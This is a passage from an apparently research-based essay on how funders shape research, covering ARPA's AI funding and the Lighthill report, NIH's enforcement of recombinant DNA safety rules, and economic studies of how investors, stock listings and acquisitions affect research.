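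No contract protected this freedom, so it depended on the next manager coming from the same community. The researchers also had few other sources of support. IBM had lost interest in AI by about 1960, and the National Research Council found that federal agencies supplied the vast majority of funding for university computing research.

### Military relevance and Heilmeier's questions

Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI its own budget line, divided into subprogrammes. This made it easier for the rest of the Defense Department and Congress to see what they were paying for. The Vietnam War was making military funding on campuses unpopular, and in November of that year Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" connection to a specific military function. Congress softened the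 wording a year later, but Roberts and his successors still had to justify AI projects by their usefulness to the armed forces.

ARPA's payments to MIT, Carnegie and Stanford hardly fell, but according to the National Research Council, its managers began to want interim reports and more tangible results. The laboratories' income was therefore a poor measure of their independence.

George Heilmeier, an engineer from the electronics company RCA, became ARPA's director in 1975 and asked anyone who wanted money a standard set of questions. He asked what they were trying to do, in plain language, how people currently did it, and what was new about their approach. He also asked who would care if it worked, what the risks were, how much it would cost, how long it would take, and which tests, midway and at the end, would show whether it had succeeded.

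These are reasonable questions from someone spending public money, especially in a field whose leaders had made some extravagant predictions. They are much easier to answer about a radar set than about a theory of reasoning. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* describes a Stanford proposal that officials admired for its ideas but that had to be completely restructured, with milestones added, to meet ARPA's new requirements. Les Earnest, who had helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

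Heilmeier also ended the custom of letting the head of the computing office choose his successor. When Licklider left in 1975, Heilmeier picked David Russell, a colonel he expected to work well with. Telepolis reports that the office lost its freedom to plan basic research and came under pressure to serve the specific needs of the armed services. Its account draws heavily on people who preferred the old system, but the choice of Russell is documented.

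### Did the speech programme meet its targets?

A stated goal helps a researcher only if the researcher and the funder agree how to measure it. In 1971 Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a machine that could follow 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, reduced this to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. The system could misunderstand up to a tenth of what was said. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund another five.

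By 1976 the Carnegie group had a system called HARPY, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, that misunderstood about 5% of test sentences. Those figures beat the target, but HARPY accepted only sentences that fitted a narrow artificial grammar, which made its task much easier. Nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start, and a joint system from SRI and another contractor was never tested. Some researchers and ARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed, and ARPA ended it without paying for the second five years. Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced a conspicuous enough device.

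ARPA settled the argument because it decided whether to renew the funding. A vague target had protected researchers while ARPA's managers were sympathetic, but once the managers became sceptical, it let them decide what counted as success. IBM kept its own speech research going, so ARPA's decision didn't end the field. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed the evaluation methods with researchers in advance. Its yearly tests spread the best techniques quickly, though critics thought they also discouraged unusual approaches.

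### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, was also worried about AI. Researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer, and grant applications were increasing. In September 1971 the council's chairman, the physicist Brian Flowers, wrote to James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, who agreed to survey the field. He spent 39 days on it and charged £491.40. The council published his survey with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

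Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and it included general work on language, vision and problem solving. He found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, and very little in B. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. The number of possible sequences of choices grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a program that chooses among ten options at each of twelve steps faces a trillion sequences. Programs avoided this problem only when people gave them detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, so Lighthill doubted that general methods would work. He expected the field to split, with A joining engineering and C joining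 biology and psychology.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B stood for basic research, which aimed to find out what kinds of mechanism can produce intelligent behaviour. He said it had produced most of the ideas and programming languages that A and C relied on. He added that everyone in AI already knew about the combinatorial explosion, and that much of their work was finding good rules of thumb to get round it. But he thought most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories, and he advised against spending a sum like £1 million at once. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. In the United States, McCarthy wrote that if one took the three categories seriously, most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately".

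The survey was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council had given him preliminary guidance. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) links this to the council's concern about costs. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so Flowers could probably have guessed roughly what Lighthill would say about category B. Donald Michie, who led the robot work at Edinburgh, had drawn a very similar map of the field for the council several years earlier, with a question mark on the bridge in the middle.

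Lighthill recommended no particular cuts, but the council lost confidence in basic AI research and did not back another major effort until after a review in 1982. Edinburgh reorganised its AI work. Lighthill wrote that year that the change had helped the university, while Michie "moved to the sidelines". In the United States the report prompted the Defense Department to set up its own panel, and ARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. The extent of Lighthill's influence on these events is disputed. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report had no effect in America, and the Mansfield Amendment had already pushed ARPA in the same direction.

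### Strategic Computing

By the early 1980s the computer scientist Robert Kahn ran DARPA's computing office and wanted to restore large-scale support for the field. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, write that he conceived his new programme "as a source of patronage for his professional family". DARPA's published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), presented it as an answer to critical problems in defence. DARPA committed $1 billion over ten years and chose three demonstration projects: a computerised assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle-management system for the Navy.

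The programme brought in a great deal of money, but about 60% of it was for industry. Of the 30 main contractors for software and AI, more than 20 were established defence companies. The National Research Council gives DARPA's spending on AI, in millions of dollars, as follows:

| Year | Basic research | Applied research | Basic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 21.6 | 56.0 | 28% |
| 1985 | 34.1 | 78.0 | 30% |
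| 1986 | 41.0 | 138.0 | 23% |
| 1987 | 44.0 | 135.5 | 25% |
| 1988 | 36.0 | 151.0 | 19% |

Officials had some freedom in labelling projects, so the shares are approximate. Still, basic research had more money in 1988 than in 1984, and researchers who wanted any of the remaining money had to help build something for one of the armed services.

The contractors struggled to meet the demonstration projects' well-publicised milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who doubted that AI was ready for so much investment, took over the computing office. He cut its AI work sharply, using the same powers Kahn had used to rescue AI four years earlier. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell by 18% in 1988. Over the next few years the government shifted its interest to supercomputers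 for problems such as weather prediction.

### The computer scientists who objected

Some computer scientists thought that DARPA should not be building these systems. In 1981, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started a mailing list about nuclear war, which grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on an earlier air-defence computer system. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, describe the group's main argument as technical. Large programs contain errors, and many are found only in use. Software that must respond immediately to a nuclear attack can't be realistically tested beforehand, and a mistake might start a war. The group opposed both Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles.

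The founders could say this partly because Xerox paid them. Its laboratory was known as a place to do computing research without pressure to apply for DARPA money, and its managers tolerated the activism without supporting it. Finn and DuPont report that military funding was so pervasive elsewhere that some members lost opportunities.

The group informed the public debate, but there is little sign that it changed Strategic Computing. DARPA kept all three military projects, and its spending on applied AI nearly tripled between 1984 and 1988. The later cuts came from missed milestones and a new manager's opinion of the technology, which overlapped with the group's claim that the systems would be unreliable. But a manager who cuts a project because it doesn't work yet may revive it when it does. The objectors also had no safety commitment to enforce. ARPA's early grants had let researchers choose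 their problems but gave them no say over how the armed forces used the results.

### Control through renewal

ARPA changed what laboratories studied by changing the conditions for the next grant and the person who judged the applications. It did not need to buy a laboratory or dismiss a professor. This was staged financing by a public agency. A laboratory that has hired staff and admitted students because of one grant is in a poor position to refuse the terms of the next. Governments used means similar to ARPA's to redirect their AI safety institutes in 2025.

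Researchers kept some freedom to pursue their own interests by describing them in military terms, as Licklider and Kahn had done for them. This worked only while the official reading the proposal was willing to accept the description.

Control also shifted towards the funder when DARPA commissioned a history of Strategic Computing in the early 1990s. The historians, Roland and Shiman, spent months arguing with DARPA's agents over who would control the findings. The first contract asked only for their best effort. When it came up for renewal eighteen months later, with a different contracting company, the new version required them to get the buyer's approval before publishing anything. A new director of the computing office then withdrew the money because he thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and DARPA's enemies would use a critical one. Roland and his employer, Duke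 University, covered the shortfall, and MIT Press published the book in 2002.

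## Recombinant DNA: a safety rule enforced by the funder, 1974–2019

ARPA's power to renew grants let it change what computer scientists studied. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biomedical research, used the same power to hold biologists to a safety promise they had made themselves. Breaking that promise had carried no penalty until NIH took it over.

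Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In a typical experiment, a researcher cuts open a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA), splices in a gene from another species and puts the plasmid into a bacterium, which copies the gene each time it divides. The bacterium was usually a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*. Other strains live in the human gut, so some biologists worried that an escaped bacterium might pass a dangerous gene to those strains.

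### A pause, then a conference

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object that the virus's genes might end up in bacteria that grow in people (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the idea. By 1974 several other groups were planning to splice genes, and the National Academy of Sciences had asked Berg to chair a committee on the risks.

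That July the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), in three leading journals. Berg and ten others asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They asked only for caution about putting DNA from animals themselves into bacteria. They also asked for an international meeting and for NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines. They admitted that nobody had demonstrated any danger. Two of the signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had pioneered gene splicing in bacteria, so they were restricting their own work.

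This pause held, unlike the physicists' pact of 1939. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), found no known violations. Johnson, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalled that his organisation also stopped work. The pause lasted only about seven months, which probably helped.

In February 1975 about 150 people from 15 countries, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Connecticut Public (2025) that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". The participants agreed to resume most experiments, provided that the precautions matched the estimated risk. The organisers set out the terms in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975). Precautions would be strictest at first and change as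 researchers learned more. Scientists would also develop weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Three kinds of work still had to wait: copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The statement dealt almost entirely with accidents. It did not cover biological weapons or changes to human genes, and it mentioned industrial use mainly as a problem for later. It had no means of enforcement, so until governments wrote their own codes, Berg and colleagues could only urge individual scientists to use the proposals as a guide.

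### From a promise to a condition of funding

NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met immediately after the Asilomar conference and adopted its terms as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH released its own guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they took effect that day in its laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). They were stricter than the Asilomar terms, as NIH acknowledged in its formal notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

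Each permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Experiments in *E. coli* also needed a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | A laboratory that draws air inwards, so that less can escape |
| P4 | An isolated facility where scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets |
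| EK1 | The laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12, with plasmids or viruses that seldom spread |
| EK2 | A further weakened system that laboratory tests showed was very unlikely to survive elsewhere |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people |

The race among several laboratories to clone the rat insulin gene in early 1977 shows how this worked. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), cloning a mixture of DNA fragments from a mammal other than a primate required P3 and EK2 containment. Researchers could lower either level by one step if they purified the fragment they wanted to 99% and showed that it had no harmful genes.

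The lead researcher had to describe the hazards and precautions in the grant application. The university's own biohazard committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, could inspect and certify the laboratory. NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the researcher's judgement, and any dispute they couldn't settle went to the national committee or NIH's recombinant DNA office. The researcher also needed a bacterium and plasmid that NIH's director had certified as EK2. In January 1977 only two plasmids qualified. Once the team had isolated the gene and shown that it was harmless, it could continue at P2 and EK1.

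A biologist who disagreed with the Asilomar statement could have ignored it. But NIH could suspend or end a researcher's grant for breaking the rules, and few biologists could do without NIH funding.

### Two breaches and a false alarm

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) was first to clone the gene, but it broke the rules while doing so. In mid-January the advisory committee approved a more convenient plasmid called pBR322, subject to more safety data. The director had not yet certified it when Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months, heard by telephone that it was approved and began using it. His group learned of the mistake on 4 February but continued examining the bacteria it had made until at least 3 March.

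William Rutter, one of the laboratory's leaders, then spoke informally to NIH's deputy director, and they decided that the group should destroy the bacteria. Neither Rutter nor his colleague Howard Goodman formally reported the breach. Ullrich repeated the work with another plasmid after NIH certified it on 18 April, and the university announced the result on 23 May. *Science* revealed the breach in September. By October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), other scientists were asking how the group had finished so quickly, because a Harvard team was taking much longer on similar experiments. The university and NIH investigated but took no further action.

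A later patent dispute with Eli Lilly produced a less innocent account. Cook-Deegan reprints the trial judge's 1995 findings that the researchers knowingly kept using the uncertified material and published data from it as if they came from the certified plasmid. Goodman had begun talking to Lilly and to Genentech, a new biotechnology company, in March 1977, and his notes from 15 March read "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." The judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the continued use. In *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), an appeals court reversed the ruling that this misconduct made the patent unenforceable, so the judge's findings were not final. But Goodman's notes strongly suggest that the group had something to gain.

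Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had helped write the guidelines and openly called the dangers imaginary. After an environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, NIH held up his recombinant DNA grants for five months, then concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout. NIH imposed no penalty on UCSF, which had actually broken the rules.

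Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, received the harshest penalty. In July 1980 he treated two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, with cells he had exposed to recombinant DNA. He had told both patients he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's review board had been considering a similar proposal for 14 months, and rejected that proposal the day after he finished the treatments. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new applications for NIH money. Cook-Deegan considers his breach of the rules protecting human subjects much more serious than the recombinant DNA violation.

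A reporter's question alerted NIH to the UCSF experiment, and rumours among blood specialists led officials to Cline. NIH's own monitoring uncovered neither breach, and its recombinant DNA office described itself as "desperately understaffed". The short list of known violations is therefore only moderate evidence that most scientists obeyed the rules.

### Work that NIH did not fund

The guidelines didn't bind companies that took no federal money. In July 1976, Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find ways to extend the guidelines to all research. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law the following year. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), counts 16 bills and more than 100 witnesses in Congress during 1977, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber.

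Several things weakened the case for a law. The advisory committee had started work and added members who were not scientists. Biologists increasingly thought accidental harm was unlikely, and the first cloned genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, believed no new regulatory machinery was necessary. Cook-Deegan thinks the outcome might have been different if news of the UCSF breach had come out that spring, when Congress was considering stricter rules. The delay in disclosing it may therefore have helped scientists keep the system they preferred.

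Some cities and states acted on their own, much as states later did with laws requiring AI safety frameworks. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business. None of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977. New York, Maryland and several other cities also made the guidelines mandatory.

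These local rules may have helped the industry, because a company could plan around known rules more easily than around the threat of a sudden ban. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* credits the Cambridge policies with helping to make the city a global centre of biotechnology. Scheffler (2025) argues that the disputes over hazards made the commercial industry possible.

Elsewhere, companies complied voluntarily. In January 1980 NIH formally invited them to register experiments and biosafety committees, and promised to protect their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their committees. Companies also asked to exceed the 10-litre limit to produce human insulin, growth hormone and other proteins on a large scale, and NIH approved several requests. Companies had reason to cooperate because a scandal could have revived the bills in Congress. But NIH had no authority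 over companies that did not register, so the register is poor evidence of how those companies behaved.

### Looser rules after 1978

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978, NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted those it thought least hazardous. It then revised the rules about every three months, adding exemptions and reducing the requirements for prior approval.

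As the laboratory rules loosened, the advisory committee turned to human gene therapy. By December 1996 it had considered 149 proposed trials. NIH's director, Harold Varmus, wanted to abolish it that year because the Food and Drug Administration was reviewing the same trials. After objections, NIH (1996) proposed to keep the committee for public discussion but cut it from 25 members to 15 and end its approval of individual trials. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's remaining role in reviewing trials. It renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee and asked it to advise on new biotechnologies more broadly. NIH kept the guidelines and the local biosafety committees.

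NIH's supporters say it relaxed the rules because the evidence had changed. Talbot, an NIH official, wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. Johnson attributed the relaxation to practical experience and to infectious disease specialists. Both men had an interest in defending the relaxation, but the Asilomar statement had already said that precautions should change with the evidence. NIH also published its 1978 proposals for comment and held a public hearing.

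Critics point to the interests of the people who wanted looser rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) argues that competition and patents increasingly overshadowed safety concerns by the late 1970s. The original advisory committee's members were all scientists, and biologists lobbied against outside control. According to the magazine Distillations, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the pause "a silly emotional response". NIH did not issue its formal plan for assessing the risks until September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation of the rules.

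The evidence explains the looser rules better than self-interest does, because the feared accidents did not happen and the Falmouth workshop took place before NIH relaxed the rules. The 1978 revision also gave outsiders more influence. At least six of the advisory committee's 25 voting members had to know about fields such as law, public health or the environment, and each local committee needed two members from outside its institution. Self-interest probably helps explain why the rules loosened so fast and why Congress never extended them to companies. But the risks turned out to be low, so scientists and companies wanted roughly what the evidence supported. Nobody knows whether NIH would have kept strict rules if the evidence had shown danger while a profitable industry was growing.

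### How much temptation the rules faced

The case meets the first condition of the test, because the biologists made their commitment before NIH began enforcing it. It is less clear that NIH had a reason to break it. NIH could rewrite the guidelines, and it wanted biomedical research to advance. But it didn't depend on selling the results, and it expected Congress to impose less flexible rules if the public lost confidence. An investor with the same control over a laboratory's funding might well have used it to speed up the work.

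Individual researchers had more reason to cheat, though most would have gained little. They could do permitted experiments with extra equipment or a less convenient plasmid, and a breach put their future grants at risk. The insulin race was different, because a few weeks could decide who got a patent. The trial judge thought it was impossible to know whether the university would have filed first if it had followed the rules.

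The case therefore passes only partly. Cline's punishment shows that NIH could penalize a breach heavily. But at UCSF, where money was at stake, the researchers kept working for about a month after learning that the plasmid was uncertified, and NIH did not punish them.

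## What studies of investors, stock listings and acquisitions found

Unlike NIH, investors and corporate buyers expect to profit from the research they pay for, so they may use their control differently. Economists have studied thousands of their deals, though much of the data predates OpenAI. The best studies separate the effect of the deal from whatever else was happening to the company.

### Contracts that shift control when a company does badly

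Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that they hope will grow fast. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) examined the contracts for 213 of these investments, made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999. The contracts divided rights to profits, voting rights and board seats separately, and many changed the division if the company missed a target. In one deal, the investors gained voting control if earnings fell below an agreed amount.

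Investors typically held about half the claim on profits, founders 30%, and employees and others the remaining 20%. Control depended much more on how the company was doing:

| Who has a majority | Board seats, normally | Board seats, if the company does badly | Votes, if managers meet every condition | Votes, if they meet none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 25% | 36% | 53% | 69% |
| Founders | 14% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
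| Neither | 61% | 52% | 24% | 19% |

This is roughly what Aghion and Bolton's 1992 model predicted. It also means that if safety testing delayed a company and made it miss a target, the founders could lose control without anyone intending it.

Investors had other ways to apply pressure. In about 15% of the deals they held back part of the money until the company met certain conditions, and in two deals they paid only 5% at the start. In 79% of deals they could demand their money back after a set period, usually about five years. But 95% of the contracts took away the investors' special rights if the company listed its shares at a high enough price, typically three times what the investors had paid.

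Kaplan and Strömberg got the contracts from 14 investment firms they already knew, and they had documents for only 59% of the companies' funding rounds. They did not test whether founders with fewer rights ran their companies differently. Bengtsson and Bernhardt (2012), in *Different Problem, Same Solution*, found in 4,561 venture contracts that each investor tends to reuse a few familiar terms. Founders who want an unusual clause, such as protection for safety testing, may therefore have to overcome investors' habits as well as their self-interest.

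### Founders who give up control

Lew Cirne founded Wily Technology, a software company, in 1997. Within two years he had raised two large rounds of funding and given investors three of the five board seats. Before the next round, the board replaced him as chief executive. His successor led Wily to a $375 million sale, but Cirne regretted the early decisions that had led to his removal. At his next company he made sure to keep control of the board and remain chief executive.

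In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) tells Cirne's story and reports a survey of 6,130 American technology and life-science start-ups, conducted between 2005 and 2012. Their median age was about six years. A founder was still chief executive in 49%, and insiders held most of the board seats in only 21%.

Wasserman gave each company one point if a founder was still chief executive and another if insiders controlled the board. About half the companies answered the survey more than once, so he could compare each of these with itself as control changed. He reports that each point of founder control reduced a company's valuation by 17.1%, or by 22.0% when he included companies that answered only once. Both figures are slightly too high because of how he converted them from logarithms. His estimates imply falls of about 15% and 18%. (The published percentages are how much *more* a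 company is worth with one point less of founder control.)

The survey can't show whether giving up control attracts the people and money that make a company valuable, or whether a company that already looks valuable attracts investors who insist on control. Wasserman leaves both possibilities open. Only 10 to 20% of the companies he invited each year responded.

Ewens and Marx (2017), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, tried to determine how replacing a founder affects a start-up's performance. They studied 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% had replaced at least one founder, and almost 40% of the replaced founders seem to have stayed in another role. Companies that replaced a founder did worse on average, but investors often replace founders because the company is already in trouble.

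Ewens and Marx therefore used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. When a state made these agreements easier to enforce, outside executives were harder to recruit and founders lost their jobs less often, while weakening the agreements had the opposite effect on founders. When the researchers used only the replacements that these legal changes explained, the result reversed, and replacing a founder made a stock listing or an attractive sale more likely. Replacement seemed to help more when the founder left the company altogether.

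One weakness of this method is that non-compete laws also affect which engineers a start-up can hire, which could directly change its prospects. Ewens and Marx (2018) also disclose that Ewens advises and invests in the firm that supplied the data. They define success as investors would, so a founder who lost the job for defending a costly safety promise could appear in their data as an obstacle the investors were right to remove.

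Other studies found less favourable results. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) found that, in a sample of 4,172 Danish start-ups, companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, though those that survived grew considerably faster. *Young Firm Manager Turnover and Performance* (Wang, 2019) found that young British companies did worse after losing senior managers.

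*The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census working paper, concentrates on founders who died prematurely, because a company's troubles could also drive employees away but seldom cause a founder's death. Employees became significantly more likely to leave after losing a founder, especially in older and larger start-ups. This supports Weiss's view that founders can put pressure on a board by threatening to quit. The effect may be larger when a founder quits, since employees can follow a living founder to a new company.

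### How Bernstein isolated the effect of a stock listing

A company that lists its shares on a stock exchange gains many new owners at once. The effect on research is hard to determine. Companies often list soon after a breakthrough, so their next inventions would probably be less impressive even without the listing. Companies that never try to list are usually too different to make a fair comparison.

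Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed on the stock market with companies that filed to list but withdrew. An earlier draft (Bernstein, 2011) describes a sample of 1,488 companies that listed and 323 that withdrew, all of which filed between 1985 and 2003. Companies with poor prospects may be more likely to withdraw, which could bias the comparison. Because companies also often withdraw when share prices fall soon after they file, Bernstein used chance movements in the NASDAQ, an American stock index with many technology companies, over the two months after each filing.

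He explains the method with three kinds of company. In the version below, the scores for patent quality are invented, and listing lowers a company's score by 4.

| Company | Score if private | Result if the market rises | Result if the market falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: lists in any market | 13 | Lists, scores 9 | Lists, scores 9 |
| Middling: lists only if the market rises | 10 | Lists, scores 6 | Stays private, scores 10 |
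| Weak: withdraws in any market | 7 | Stays private, scores 7 | Stays private, scores 7 |
| Total | | 22 | 26 |

If we simply compare listed companies with private ones, listing appears to have no effect. The listed companies score 9, 9 and 6, and the private ones 10, 7 and 7, so both groups average 8. The damage from listing is hidden because stronger companies are more likely to list.

Comparing the two markets instead cancels out the companies' differences in strength, because each column has the same three companies. The total is 4 points lower when the market rises, and the only other difference is that one more company lists, so listing must have lowered that company's score by 4 points. With real companies, Bernstein in effect divided the difference in patent quality by the difference in the chance of listing, after allowing for industry and filing year.

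The method works only if the market's movements in those two months affect a company's later patents solely through its decision to list. To check this, Bernstein compared companies that met a sharp fall with others that filed the same year, and found them similar in age, finances and earlier patents. He also scored each patent against others from the same year and technology, so that a slump across a whole field would not distort the result. Market movements after a company had decided whether to list did not predict the quality of its patents, as he would expect if the method was sound.

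Bernstein measured the quality of a company's patents by how often later patents cited them. In his 2011 draft, the simple comparison showed no difference in quality between companies that listed and companies that withdrew their plans to list. The market-based method showed a large fall after listing, which the published version puts at 40% over five years. The number of patents did not change, so companies seem to have moved towards safer, more conventional projects.

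According to a Stanford summary by Andrews (2013), inventors at companies that went public were about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies hired new inventors and bought other businesses. Almost a third of their patents over the five years came from these acquisitions, and these were better than the patents the companies produced themselves.

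Bernstein thinks that managers' fear for their jobs explains part of the change. Novelty fell less at companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to remove. This suggests that shielding managers from shareholders can protect unusual research, which is relevant to Anthropic's 2026 stock listing. The evidence is weaker than for the main result, because companies chose their own chairs. Bernstein also considers the more innocent explanation that new capital lets companies concentrate on selling what they have already invented.

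His estimate comes only from companies like the middling one in the table. The method gives no information about companies so sought after that they would list in any market, and the most prominent AI companies may well be among them. Also, 95 of the 323 withdrawals happened in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst.

### Research after an acquisition

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, compared companies acquired in friendly mergers with companies whose mergers collapsed for reasons unrelated to their research, such as the 1987 stock market crash. The novelty of the acquired companies' patents fell by about 60% relative to the others. The fall occurred only when the buyer was a conglomerate, a company that owns businesses in several industries.

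Like Aghion and Tirole, Seru stresses that researchers know more than head office, and he thinks they may present their projects too favourably when divisions compete for money. Managers who expect this become reluctant to start novel projects. The fall in novel research was larger where the buyer already moved money actively between divisions. Seru also found that conglomerates with more novel research tended to let divisions control their own research budgets. A buyer could therefore limit the fall by letting the acquired company control its own research budget.

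Seru chose which failed deals to include by reading news reports, so the comparison depends on his judgement. Koh, Wang and You (2020) made a similar comparison and also found that acquired companies became less innovative, but research productivity rose after the mergers they studied. The buyers in Seru's sample formed more alliances and joint ventures with other companies, and he found no fall in the buyers' value. These buyers may have moved some of the novel research elsewhere.

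Mergers can also increase invention. Creanza studied the wave of American mergers around 1900 and found that patenting by the merged companies rose about fourfold, and breakthrough patents sixfold, compared with companies in the same technological area that did not merge. Most of those mergers combined competitors, so the result does not necessarily contradict Seru's. The merged companies may have been large enough to fund research that none could have afforded alone. AI laboratories that need a rich owner's computing power might benefit in the same way.

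*Specialized Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, by Bena, Erel and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on who chooses research topics. It compared the text of patents by the same lead inventors before and after their companies were sold. After a completed merger, the inventors' patents became 28.9% to 46.8% more specific to the work of the buyer's own inventors. Hart and Moore's chef similarly learned the cuisine that the yacht's owner wanted. Patents alone can't show whether the researchers followed orders or simply saw which work would be useful to the new owner.

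### Projects that buyers shut down

A buyer can also end a project. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) asked whether drug companies buy possible competitors to close them. Their data covered more than 35,000 drug projects over 21 years, according to the Smith School of Business' *Killer Acquisitions*. Among acquired projects, they compared those that overlapped with the buyer's existing products to those that did not. If buyers stopped projects only because the science was disappointing, overlap should have made little difference.

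Cunningham and colleagues reported in slides from 2020 that buyers were 23.4% less likely to continue developing an acquired drug when it overlapped with their own. The effect was concentrated in markets with little competition, where the buyer had the most to lose from a new drug. The researchers estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions, or about 50 a year, were made to shut down a competing project.

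Economists Incorporated's *“Killer Acquisitions” in the Pharmaceutical Industry* offers another explanation. A company that already sells a similar drug may recognise a bad candidate sooner, stop work early and still bring as many good drugs to market. The consultancy notes that the study did not measure how many drugs reached patients, but still calls the evidence strongly suggestive. Cunningham and colleagues say that better project selection does not explain their results, though they also estimate that more than nine in ten acquisitions were not killer acquisitions.

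### Staff who leave after an acquisition

Employees of a start-up seldom choose its buyer, so Kim (2019), in *Predictable Exodus*, treats an acquisition as close to assigning them to a new employer at random. Kim used records covering both employers and employees to measure how long they stayed. In the first year, 33% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of ordinary recruits with similar skills and experience (Somers, *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*).

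The comparison shows that buying a company is a poor way to hire people. It does not show how many employees would have left if the start-up had stayed independent, because the ordinary recruits had chosen their new employer. In Seru's study, inventors left at similar rates whether or not the merger went ahead, so some of the gap that Kim found may reflect how often start-up employees change jobs anyway. However, the patents of the average inventor in an acquired company lost more than half their impact.

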